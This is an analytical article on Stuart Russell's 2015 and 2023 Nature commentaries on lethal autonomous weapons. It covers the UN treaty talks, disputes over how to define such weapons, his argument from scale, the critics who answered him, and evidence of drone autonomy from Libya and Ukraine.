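# Stuart Russell's Nature commentaries on AI weapons, 2015 and 2023

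## The two commentaries and the UN talks they addressed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has written two commentaries in the journal *Nature* about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack human targets without further human intervention. The first, "Take a stand on AI weapons", appeared in the issue of 28 May 2015. In it, Russell told researchers in AI and robotics that they had to decide whether to support or oppose such weapons. The second, "AI weapons: Russia's war in Ukraine shows why the world must enact a ban", came out on 21 February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both commentaries address the UN talks in Geneva, where governments have argued since 2014 about whether these weapons need a treaty of their own.

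### What each piece asks for

The 2015 commentary opened a *Nature* feature, *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence* (2015), in which four researchers each described a social risk from intelligent machines and how they would address it. The other three wrote about civilian life. In *Shape the debate, don't shy from it* (2015), Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, urged colleagues to talk to the public about AI themselves. Russ Altman of Stanford University wanted the medical benefits of AI to reach patients fairly. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University described robots that recognise their own limits and ask people for help. The physicist Max Tegmark announced the feature in *AI Ethics in Nature* (2015), on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. He mentioned the subject of Russell's contribution only, and pointed readers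 to a podcast by Russell on the same theme.

Russell addressed the 2015 piece to his own profession. He wrote that the Geneva talks might lead to a treaty or might leave things as they were, and he made clear that he feared the second outcome. He asked his field to take a position, which it had not yet done, but he did not propose any treaty text.

The 2023 comment fills pages 620 to 623 of *Nature*'s volume 614, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), the yearly account of his research centre at Berkeley. This time Russell demanded a ban. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues cite the comment among the many calls for prohibition or treaties over two to three decades. This account of Russell's 2023 position relies on descriptions like theirs and on what he said elsewhere in the same months,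 chiefly in an interview at a summit on military AI in The Hague the week before the comment appeared, and in evidence to a House of Lords committee that June.

The theme in The Hague was the responsible use of military AI, and Russell thought the organisers were starting with the wrong question. In the Zeta Alpha interview *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he asked listeners to imagine a conference on the responsible use of biological weapons. He said that somebody has to decide whether a weapon should exist before anyone discusses how to use it well.

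The change from "decide" to "ban" in the two *Nature* titles more likely reflects a change of audience than a change of mind. Russell helped launch an open letter calling for a ban in July 2015, two months after the first commentary, and he told Zeta Alpha that the letter had grown out of the *Nature* article. In 2015 he was addressing scientists who had not yet taken a view, and by 2023 he was addressing governments that had spent nine years without agreeing on one.

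### What makes a weapon autonomous

In 2015, Russell used examples to explain which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons. An armed quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, counts if it searches a city for enemy combatants and kills them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones do not, because people make all the targeting decisions. In The Hague, he added that whoever launches a cruise missile enters the coordinates where it will land and must have good reason to believe that a legitimate target is there. Launching without such a reason can be a war crime. Someone who sends a quadcopter to clear a district chooses the area, but no one chooses which people it attacks.

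In his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell wrote that, to an AI researcher, the autonomy at stake is exactly the kind a chess program has. People write the program and press the start button, but it soon reaches positions nobody has ever seen and chooses which piece to move and which enemy piece to take. This requires no self-awareness or evil intent. A weapon has this kind of autonomy because it acts on information that its camera picks up after launch, which the operator did not have when sending it off.

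This matches what Lundgren and Wood, two philosophers who work on military technology, call the "standard view" in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all hold some version of it. Lundgren and Wood object that it covers far too much, including missile interceptors and landmines, which armies have had for decades and which select and engage targets without an operator. Russell avoids part of that problem by counting a weapon as lethal only when its targets include humans, which excludes missile defence. The Israeli Harpy is still a borderline case. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. It hunts for radars, but people may well be standing next to them. The UN expert group's agreed wording of 2026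 has a similar problem. It covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and Lundgren and Wood point out that falling debris from an intercepted object could meet that description.

The British Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more narrowly. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. In evidence to the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), Russell interpreted British usage as calling a machine that follows an identifiable set of rules merely "automated". That label covers most of what other countries call autonomous weapons, and would also cover the quadcopter in the city. A minister can therefore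 renounce autonomous weapons in good conscience and give up nothing, in Russell's words, "except for weapons that may never exist".

He had been puzzled that a country would oppose a ban on weapons it had promised never to use, and the definition was the only explanation that made sense to him. The definition also makes a ban harder to draft. Negotiators who begin with a broad definition can add conditions to limit the ban to certain kinds of autonomous weapons. If they begin with a definition that no machine satisfies, the ban won't apply to anything, whatever conditions they add. This problem had already arisen in 2016, when Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, replied to a letter from AI researchers who wanted the government to consider a ban. He wrote that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist and that it was too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define".

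Russell's account is out of date on one point, because the ministry had already replaced the 2017 doctrine when he gave evidence. According to Lundgren and Wood, the 2022 text softened the definition but did not fully adopt the standard view, and it repeated a narrower version of the disclaimer, that the UK has no armed autonomous *aircraft* systems and does not intend to develop them. They agree with Russell on the main point, and write that the older definition appears to have been designed for a political aim.

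Britain was not alone in this. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*, a 2024 reprint of a *Nature* news feature, lists several official definitions that no existing weapon would meet. China's requires a weapon that learns and expands its own functions beyond human expectations. Germany's includes self-awareness, which Russell mocked as a demand for a weapon that gets up one day and decides, without orders, to attack Russia. Germany's definition is especially awkward for supporters of a ban because Germany had spoken against autonomous killing in Geneva, and a definition this strict can make such a promise meaningless as well as support a denial.

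### The Geneva talks and what Russell heard there

The forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its specific rules are in five separate protocols, each about one kind of weapon, such as the protocol that bans blinding lasers. A legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which the states that join it would be obliged to follow, could become a sixth protocol.

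CCW member states decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 states have ratified the convention. The consensus rule affects the wording of texts long before anybody casts a formal veto. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, described how delegates put a disputed phrase in square brackets, offer a weaker one beside it, and keep weakening the wording until the last objector accepts it. Løvold was reporting on the November 2026 conference, which ended in an agreement to keep talking until 2028.

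This forum requires consensus, but treaties can be adopted without it. In his 2022 essay, Russell, who had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, cited that treaty as an example. It stalled in the Conference on Disarmament, which also requires consensus, but the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996.

Russell attended the CCW's April 2015 meeting as an invited expert and reported governments' positions in the first *Nature* commentary. Several wanted an immediate ban. Germany said it would not accept an autonomous system alone deciding over life and death, and Japan said it had no plan to build robots that could kill with no human in the loop. Neither statement committed its government to a treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, which Russell described as the three countries leading the technology, called a treaty unnecessary. Each already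 reviewed new weapons internally for compliance with international law, and they considered that enough.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. The argument that internal weapons reviews make a new treaty unnecessary has a real basis, since a weapon that cannot meet these rules is illegal whether or not a special treaty mentions it. Russell returned to this argument before the Lords in 2023, saying that if legality under existing law settles the matter, no weapon ever needs a new arms control treaty. The argument also ignores what an opponent might do. Russell called it a policy of "military suicide" for a country to hold back from a decisive weapon while insisting that its enemies remain free to build it.

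Nearly everyone at the UN talks in Geneva agreed that attacks must remain under "meaningful human control", but Russell noted in 2015 that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant. Eight years later he was still dissatisfied. He told Zeta Alpha that about 70 countries had endorsed the idea of banning weapons that operate completely outside human control. But no one was proposing to build a weapon that starts wars on its own initiative. The weapons under discussion are ones that somebody sends on a mission, and agreement on those "tends to evaporate".

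### How Russell came to the subject

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell, who sat on its Northern California committee, to ask him to support a new campaign against "killer robots". The organisation had spent decades investigating atrocities committed by people. Its email warned that such robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains human soldiers.

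He found this confusing, because an organisation that knew better than most what soldiers do to civilians was now presenting human soldiers as the safer option. The claim that machines could not tell civilians from combatants bothered him too, since this is a recognition problem and AI researchers solve recognition problems. He recalled in The Hague that he took the argument as "sort of an insult" and thought, "I bet you we can solve that problem." If the case against autonomous weapons rests entirely on their mistakes, it gets weaker as computer vision improves. American and British delegates soon argued the opposite, that automated target identification would be more precise than soldiers and would spare civilians. In the 2022 essay Russell called the campaign's focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake".

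Russell still had some concerns about errors. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that an enemy could paint patterns on a lamppost to make a weapon's software identify it as a tank. He also doubted that any laboratory could test whether a machine judges proportionality well, because that judgement depends heavily on the wider military situation. He said development had gone more slowly than most AI researchers expected, partly because American officials worried that indiscriminate attacks would break the law. The argument from error has therefore had more effect than "strategic mistake" suggests, at least while the errors last.

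Russell came to support a ban because he expected the technology to lead to small, cheap weapons that a few people could launch in enormous numbers. His two accounts differ slightly on when he reached this forecast. In the 2023 interview, he says he wrote back to Human Rights Watch disagreeing with its reasons but supporting a ban on these grounds. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he replies to the email by suggesting only that computer scientists adopt a professional rule ("Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans"), and he reaches the forecast two years later while preparing for Geneva. He may have written more than once, but in both accounts he had the argument before the first *Nature* commentary appeared.

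Russell's tasks at the CCW meeting were to clarify what "autonomy" meant, say whether such weapons were technically feasible, and weigh the case for and against them. He had concluded that appeals to morality and honour would not move governments that distrusted one another on both, so he appealed to their security interests. This did not go as he had hoped. Afterwards he was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British, who he suspects wanted to keep their military lead.

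Russell's objection is narrower than the phrase "AI weapons" in both titles might suggest. He accepts military AI for detecting surprise attacks, analysing intelligence and running logistics. He does not object to antimissile systems, which choose their own targets but aim at missiles, and he leaves out remotely piloted drones because a person flies them. He also does not want scientists to refuse defence work. He told the Lords that "if your taxes are paying someone to die in your defence", it is hardly moral to refuse to help protect them. He treats large autonomous machines as a separate question. Autonomous submarines are too expensive to buy by the million and meet few civilians under water, but he sees a danger that two hostile vessels could collide, or misread each other, and start a fight that neither government ordered.

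## The 2015 argument: what could be built and where it would lead

Russell based his 2015 *Nature* commentary on a forecast that militaries would be able to deploy lethal autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", whether or not the law allowed it. He expected the weapons to later become small and extremely numerous, which worried him more than anything the early models might do.

### Parts that only needed combining

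Russell thought that by 2015 AI and robotics had already produced every component such a weapon requires, including flying platforms, perception, mapping, tactical decisions and long-term planning, and that these only had to be combined. He thought a search-and-destroy mission in a city could draw on the technology of self-driving cars and on DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. The cars were the better evidence because they already tracked pedestrians and vehicles on real streets. DQN had learned by playing the same games repeatedly for a score, and a battle can't be repeated in that way and has no score to learn from.

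He also pointed to two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) aimed to make small rotorcraft fly at speed through streets and buildings without a pilot. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) aimed to let teams of aircraft carry out a strike mission when jamming had cut them off from their commander. Russell read both as a preview of planned autonomous weapons. That was partly his inference, since DARPA presented CODE as a way for one person to direct six or more aircraft, when each aircraft then needed several people. Even so, DARPA expected the number of people per aircraft to fall sharply, and Russell's larger argument depends on that number.

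In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners put autonomous weapons 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". The estimates may differ partly because people had different ideas of how well the weapons had to work. Nobody would accept a self-driving car that fails one time in five, but Russell wrote that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an army worried about failures could send three.

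The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. This assumes the failures are independent, which is doubtful for three weapons running the same software on the same foggy scene. The success rate falls to about 90% if half of each weapon's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, and to 80%, the same as for a single weapon, if all of them do.

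The sum also leaves out the harm a failure can do, since a weapon can fail by attacking the wrong person. If every failure were a wrongful attack, and failures were independent, sending three weapons would lead to at least one wrongful attack 48.8% of the time. An 80% success rate may satisfy a commander who only wants the target destroyed, but one who has to obey the law of war needs to know what happens in the other 20% of cases.

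### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law contains no rule written for autonomous weapons, but Russell thought its general rules might still apply. He named distinction, proportionality and military necessity, which requires an attack to serve a military need. In 2015 he wrote that all three required subjective judgements that were difficult or impossible for the AI systems of the day.

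Russell misdated the requirements of military necessity, distinction and proportionality by attributing all three to the 1949 Geneva Convention. Four conventions date from that year, and they mostly protect people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands, such as wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians under occupation. States set out the detailed rules on distinction and proportionality in attack in 1977, in Additional Protocol I. The US Army's Lieber Code had already defined military necessity in 1863.

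Russell also dated the Martens Clause to 1977, but it first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare and is named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens. His date may have come from the preamble to Additional Protocol II of 1977, which matches the version of the clause he quoted in his 2022 essay. Under the clause, people whom no treaty covers can still rely on basic principles of humanity and on the public conscience. In 2015 Russell described it as a ban on weapons that violate these principles. That is stronger than its wording, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself.

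The United States and Israel, two of the three countries that Russell named as leaders in the technology, are not bound by Additional Protocol I because they have never ratified it. But both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, so his legal argument still holds.

Its more serious weakness is that it applied to the AI of 2015. Russell acknowledged in the 2022 essay that machines probably could not beat people at recognising legitimate targets in 2015, and that they had improved since. His main argument doesn't have this weakness, because better AI makes the outcome he feared easier to reach.

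### From one weapon to a million

Russell's "overriding concern" in 2015 was the probable endpoint of the technology. He expected physics to limit these weapons more than shortcomings in their AI would. A smaller flying robot is more agile and harder to shoot down, but it has a shorter range and must still carry something lethal. Even within those limits, he expected militaries to deploy such machines "in the millions", leaving people "utterly defenceless".

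The commentary gave little explanation of why there would be millions. Russell explained this later on a Future of Life Institute podcast with Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone swarms and unconventional weapons (*Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, 2021). Computer scientists call a system scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Google can answer billions of queries by adding computers, without needing a person for each query. Remotely piloted drones are not scalable in this sense because each additional aircraft needs more human attention. Once weapons choose their own targets, the size of an attack is limited only by how many weapons the attacker can buy.

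In the 2022 essay, Russell imagined a lethal quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and a million of them in a regular shipping container. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which gives each weapon 67 cubic centimetres, or a cube about 4 centimetres on each side. In a 20-foot container, each would have about 33 cubic centimetres. These figures are for a container completely filled with weapons, with no packaging or release equipment. Weight is probably the tighter limit, because a container can carry a little under 30 tonnes, or less than 30 grams per weapon. Russell called the scenario speculative, and it depends on a product that nobody was selling when he wrote.

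Russell concluded that autonomous weapons would end up as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He thought the label was self-evident if one person could type a command and kill a million people. He considered these weapons worse than nuclear ones in some respects. They leave buildings intact and the ground free of radiation, so an attacker loses nothing of value. A conflict can also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any threshold that would make governments stop, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable.

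Kallenborn also thinks swarms could count as weapons of mass destruction, but for a different reason. He associates the term with harm that the attacker cannot control, as when the wind changes and blows a chemical agent the wrong way. In a swarm whose members share information, one drone that mistakes a civilian for a soldier could pass the mistake to 10,000 others. Russell was more worried about a swarm that works as intended. An attacker could program it to kill all the men of fighting age in a city, or every member of an ethnic group.

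This is the deeper reason Russell came to see the campaign's focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. Campaigners and governments disagreed about how accurate the machines would be, but both assumed accuracy was what mattered. In a selective massacre, accuracy makes the weapon more dangerous. Russell wrote that the argument over targeting had distracted both sides from how these weapons would affect the balance of power among states and armed groups, and people's basic right to security.

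His appeal to governments' own interests relied on a precedent. American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would be a cheap means of mass extermination. Richard Nixon became convinced that such weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. Russell hoped the United States and Britain would see that they had already accepted this reasoning. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because armies gave up little by renouncing germs, which were of doubtful use on a battlefield, while small armed drones are useful to armies long before anyone owns a million of them.

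The argument from scale also supports a narrower ban than the one Russell wanted. If the danger lies in small, cheap anti-personnel weapons, a treaty could prohibit autonomous weapons below a certain size and still allow autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell discussed this compromise with supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons in 2019 and thought it better than nothing, but he still preferred a total ban. Accepting a size limit would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit.

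### *Slaughterbots*

Russell found that journalists kept illustrating the subject with the Terminator, which made people think of conscious machines and science fiction. In 2017 he worked with the effects company Space Digital on a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute paid for. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter and how it can be used in selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such weapons against the US Congress and university students in several countries. The film premiered at the November 2017 CCW meeting and soon had millions of views online. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

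Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, answered in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. According to Mind Matters (2018), which quotes him at length, Scharre thought the plot relied on assumptions ranging from questionable to "completely fanciful". It worked only if defences against tiny drones were useless, governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists could coordinate large-scale attacks.

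None of these assumptions is about AI, so showing that the components exist can't establish whether they are true. The criticism also applies to the 2015 commentary. When Russell wrote "utterly defenceless", he assumed that nobody would develop a cheap way to stop small drones, and his only argument for this was their agility and size. But an attack could be catastrophic even if most of the weapons were stopped. If defenders destroyed 90% of a hundred thousand weapons, ten thousand would still get through.

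### Would civilians be safer?

Russell called the claim that autonomous weapons protect civilians perhaps the most serious argument in their favour. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made this argument in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). He argued that soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, fear, frustration or inexperience, none of which affect a robot. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it, and it can take in more information than a person before it shoots. Arkin suggested that robots working alongside soldiers could also report violations, which might make the soldiers behave better. He thought there might be a moral duty to use such machines if they followed the law of war better than people do.

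In his contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* (2015), Arkin wrote that he was against killing in all its forms and called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He admitted that recognising targets, and people who are out of the fight, was still an unsolved technical problem, and he expected the work to take considerable time. He therefore argued mainly for continuing research, and would have preferred campaigners to ask for a moratorium rather than a ban.

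Russell replied that the argument assumes militaries will use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If autonomy halves the number of civilians who die in each attack, but low cost and low risk make attacks ten times as common, five times as many civilians die. Other people may also use the weapons, against other targets and with less care. Arkin describes what a well-designed machine could do for an army that wants to spare civilians, and Russell objects that many buyers won't want to spare them. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on who gets the weapons and how often they use them, and tests of target recognition cannot measure either.

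Russell was more dismissive of the related hope that robots would fight robots and spare soldiers' lives. He wrote that if such a fight could settle a war, so could a game of tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

In July 2015, IEEE Spectrum journalist Evan Ackerman argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter (2015) calling for one. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him saying that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing", so engineers should work on making armed robots ethical. He thought a robot could apply rules of engagement by checking whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. But a robot could mistakenly conclude that a child with a toy gun, the example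 in Human Rights Watch's email to Russell, has a weapon and is pointing it.

Russell, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Toby Walsh answered Ackerman in the same magazine. Arkin then joined the debate, and the version of his essay that Georgia Tech (2015) posted on 5 August links the phrase "calling for an outright ban" to their article. Arkin argued that a ban was premature because nobody yet knew whether the machines would protect civilians better, whereas Ackerman had argued that a ban would fail whatever the research found.

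The philosopher Patrick Lin, who was sympathetic to a ban, told Gizmodo that any AI research could end up in a weapon, from autonomous cars to chatbots. Scharre likewise thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was too widespread to stop. Keith Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* (2022), called Russell's position "arguably naïve" because adversaries would not be so scrupulous. But Scott described that position as a demand to stop all research in the field, which is broader than Russell's actual position.

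In the 2022 essay, Russell pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which he considered quite effective, partly because of their moral simplicity, even though the underlying chemistry and biology are widespread. By his argument from scale, a ban could prevent the disaster he feared even if it didn't stop someone from converting a few hobby drones in a garage. An attack with a million weapons requires factories, which governments can find.

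The objection about verification is harder to answer. Burt (2023), in *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'*, points out that many current weapons require an operator to approve each attack, and that a technical upgrade can remove this requirement. An army could therefore buy a million legal drones and make them illegal afterwards. Burt, who works on military drones and supports a treaty, raised this as a reason to act soon. It also means inspectors couldn't rely on examining the hardware, unless the treaty restricted all small armed drones.

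### What happened to the forecast

When Russell showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist "for another 25 or 30 years". Russell likes to follow this story with the Kargu, a small Turkish loitering munition that flies on rotors, but his accounts differ on when it was revealed. In the essay, he says the manufacturer had revealed it earlier that year. In his 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, he says the company announced it three weeks after the ambassador spoke.

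The essay is right. In October 2017, Daily Sabah's *Turkey’s 'kamikaze drone' is ready for action* (2017) reported that the manufacturer, STM, had first exhibited its family of attack drones at an arms fair that May and had already started mass production. STM gives the same date in STM ThinkTech's *Kamikaze İnsansız Hava Araçları*. The three weeks probably come from Expodefensa, a fair in Colombia that December. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) reported that STM was presenting the Kargu 2 there "for the first time", while EDR Magazine's *Killer drones from Turkey* (2017) said only that it was the Kargu's first appearance in Latin America. The correct order makes the ambassador look worse, because the drone was already on sale when he spoke.

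STM advertised an autonomous mode and software that could detect and classify people as well as vehicles. If the product worked as advertised, it fits Russell's "within years". The evidence usually cited that it did is a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on the war in Libya. Russell wrote in the essay that in 2020 Kargus had autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, but he added the word "autonomously" himself. The panel said that unmanned combat aircraft and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had pursued these forces, but did not say which weapon carried out which attack. It did describe the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

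Burt thinks this description came from the manufacturer's claims and that there is no clear evidence the Kargu could operate autonomously. His doubts are somewhat more credible because he wants a ban, and a confirmed case would help his cause. Russell also said the Libyan attacks broke the rule of military necessity because the fighters were in full retreat. The law supports this claim less clearly, since soldiers who retreat without surrendering generally remain lawful targets.

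Libya is therefore weak evidence that a machine chose to kill someone, but the forecast that such weapons would be feasible doesn't depend on that case. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, Russell had polled colleagues by early 2023 and found they agreed that a graduate student could produce the technology. Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone* reports that the Turkish armed forces have had the Kargu since 2018 and that STM has delivered it to more than ten countries. The campaigners' estimate of 20 to 30 years and the ambassador's estimate were both far too long.

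No army or armed group is known to have carried out the kind of attack that worried Russell most, in which thousands of small anti-personnel weapons pick out their own victims. In 2015 he gave no date for the millions of weapons he described, so their absence doesn't refute him, but the central part of his argument remains untested. The Kargu, at 6.3 kilograms, is much heavier than the weapon he imagined, and a shipping container could carry fewer than 5,000. A manufacturer would need a buyer for a million weapons, and would have to make each one more than 200 times lighter to fit them all in a container.

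## The 2023 case for a ban, the war in Ukraine and the treaty talks

As its title indicates, Russell's 2023 *Nature* comment calls for a ban on AI weapons and uses Russia's war in Ukraine as its main evidence. The more detailed arguments below come mostly from his interview in The Hague and his evidence to the House of Lords that year.

### What the war had shown by 2023

When Zeta Alpha asked Russell in The Hague whether the war had changed his thinking, he explained why a ban had become harder to get, but not why the war made one more necessary. He said it had become "ridiculously hard" to make progress in Geneva because Russia kept trying to shut the discussions down. China had largely sided with Russia, which made it harder for China and the United States to trust each other, and he considered that lack of trust the major problem.

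In June 2023, Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that some quadcopters in Ukraine dropped grenades on soldiers in trenches while others spotted targets for artillery. The drones he described were remotely piloted, and he thought both uses were probably raising casualties. He gave them as an example of the "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have a new weapon. Supporters of autonomous weapons say they keep soldiers out of harm's way, and Russell answered that this is true only until the enemy has them too.

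In early 2023, the war in Ukraine was mostly a warning by analogy about fully autonomous weapons. As the war's first year ended, CITRIS reported that Ukraine had semi-autonomous attack drones, that Russia claimed to have AI weapons, and that experts thought fully autonomous drones might soon be used in combat. The main military reason to expect them was jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

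### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A remote pilot steers a drone by radio while watching video that the drone sends back over a similar link. A jammer overwhelms these signals with radio noise. Radio signals weaken with distance, so the drone receives the pilot's commands worst at the end of the flight, when it is far from the pilot and close to a jammer beside the target. A drone that selects its own target needs no link at that point, so jamming the link does not stop it.

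Autonomy also protects the pilots, because an enemy can trace their radio signals. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* describes how Russian forces captured and executed nine Ukrainian drone operators in the Kursk region in October 2024. In April 2024, Russell told a journalist writing a feature for *Nature*, which *Scientific American* reprinted, that it was "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had moved to fully autonomous weapons because jamming was so effective.

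But armies can counter jamming without letting machines choose targets. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control despite radio jamming but limits the drone's range. Another remedy is terminal guidance, in which a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone on its final approach. According to Trench Art, AI targeting first reached large-scale use in 2025 on FPV drones, short-range quadcopters that pilots fly by onboard video, and then in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. A drone that only finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose isn't a lethal autonomous weapon, but it already carries much of the hardware and software that one would need.

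### How far autonomy has gone in Ukraine

Analysts in 2025 found less autonomy than Russell had described. In March, the Washington think tank CSIS concluded in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI systems might operate without direct human control but typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. In June, the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected that to change within 18 months.

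In June 2026, ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* reported a Ukrainian arms maker's claim that drones acting on their own had attacked soldiers in a trial near Bakhmut. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, wrote that the drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry, and that the test had taken place two years earlier. If the claim is true, Russell's remark of April 2024 was roughly right about what was possible but wrong about how common it was. However, the claim comes from a company that sells weapons, as did the claims about the Kargu.

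On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers.

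The drone seems to have been aiming at a petrol station, and it killed three people it had not selected, although that headline suggests it picked them out. If the investigators are right, the strike is good evidence of autonomous targeting, but not of a weapon that seeks out people.

The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026 are harder to classify. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Russia was increasingly using drones with AI target detection there to get round jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that when jamming disrupts one of these drones, its standard program keeps it searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while another program makes it strike wherever it happens to be. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports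 that he also said electronic warfare could neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people, but it is unclear whether software chose that target.

These incidents resemble the errors that Human Rights Watch warned about in 2013 more than the deliberate mass killing that Russell fears. They also show a danger that his argument from scale leaves out, which is that a city that jams an autonomous drone may only divert it into a different building.

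Twelve days before that strike, activists said in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. The activists were campaigning for a treaty, so they had little reason to understate the problem.

Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025 (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, 2026), or about 2,250 a day. For 2026, Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026), or roughly 3,300 euros each. None of these figures shows in how many strikes software chose the target. They do show that small drones arrived in the millions, as Russell predicted in 2015, but most still had pilots.

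Some of the more impressive demonstrations aren't evidence of lethal autonomy either. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes an interceptor that automated 95% of an engagement, but its target was another drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* reports that Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first, which is different from deciding whom to attack.

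### How Russell would enforce a ban

Russell conceded to the Lords that software for autonomous weapons will spread and that trying to contain it is probably futile. He wanted a ban to apply to the physical weapons, and in The Hague he proposed borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, companies that make listed chemicals have to account for their production, check that their customers are genuine and know where the chemicals go. Drone makers could do the same, and would have to refuse an order for five million quadcopters from a post office box in Libya.

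This might well stop an armed group, but it would do little about a government at war, whose identity and purpose are already known. Russell also told the Lords that under a ban nobody could easily hide large-scale manufacture, but by 2026 small armed drones were being mass-produced legally and openly. An inspector who found a factory making a million of them would still need to know how they choose their targets to tell whether it was breaking the ban. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows how easily parts get past controls on customers, and Russell had noted in The Hague that foreign chips were still turning up in tanks.

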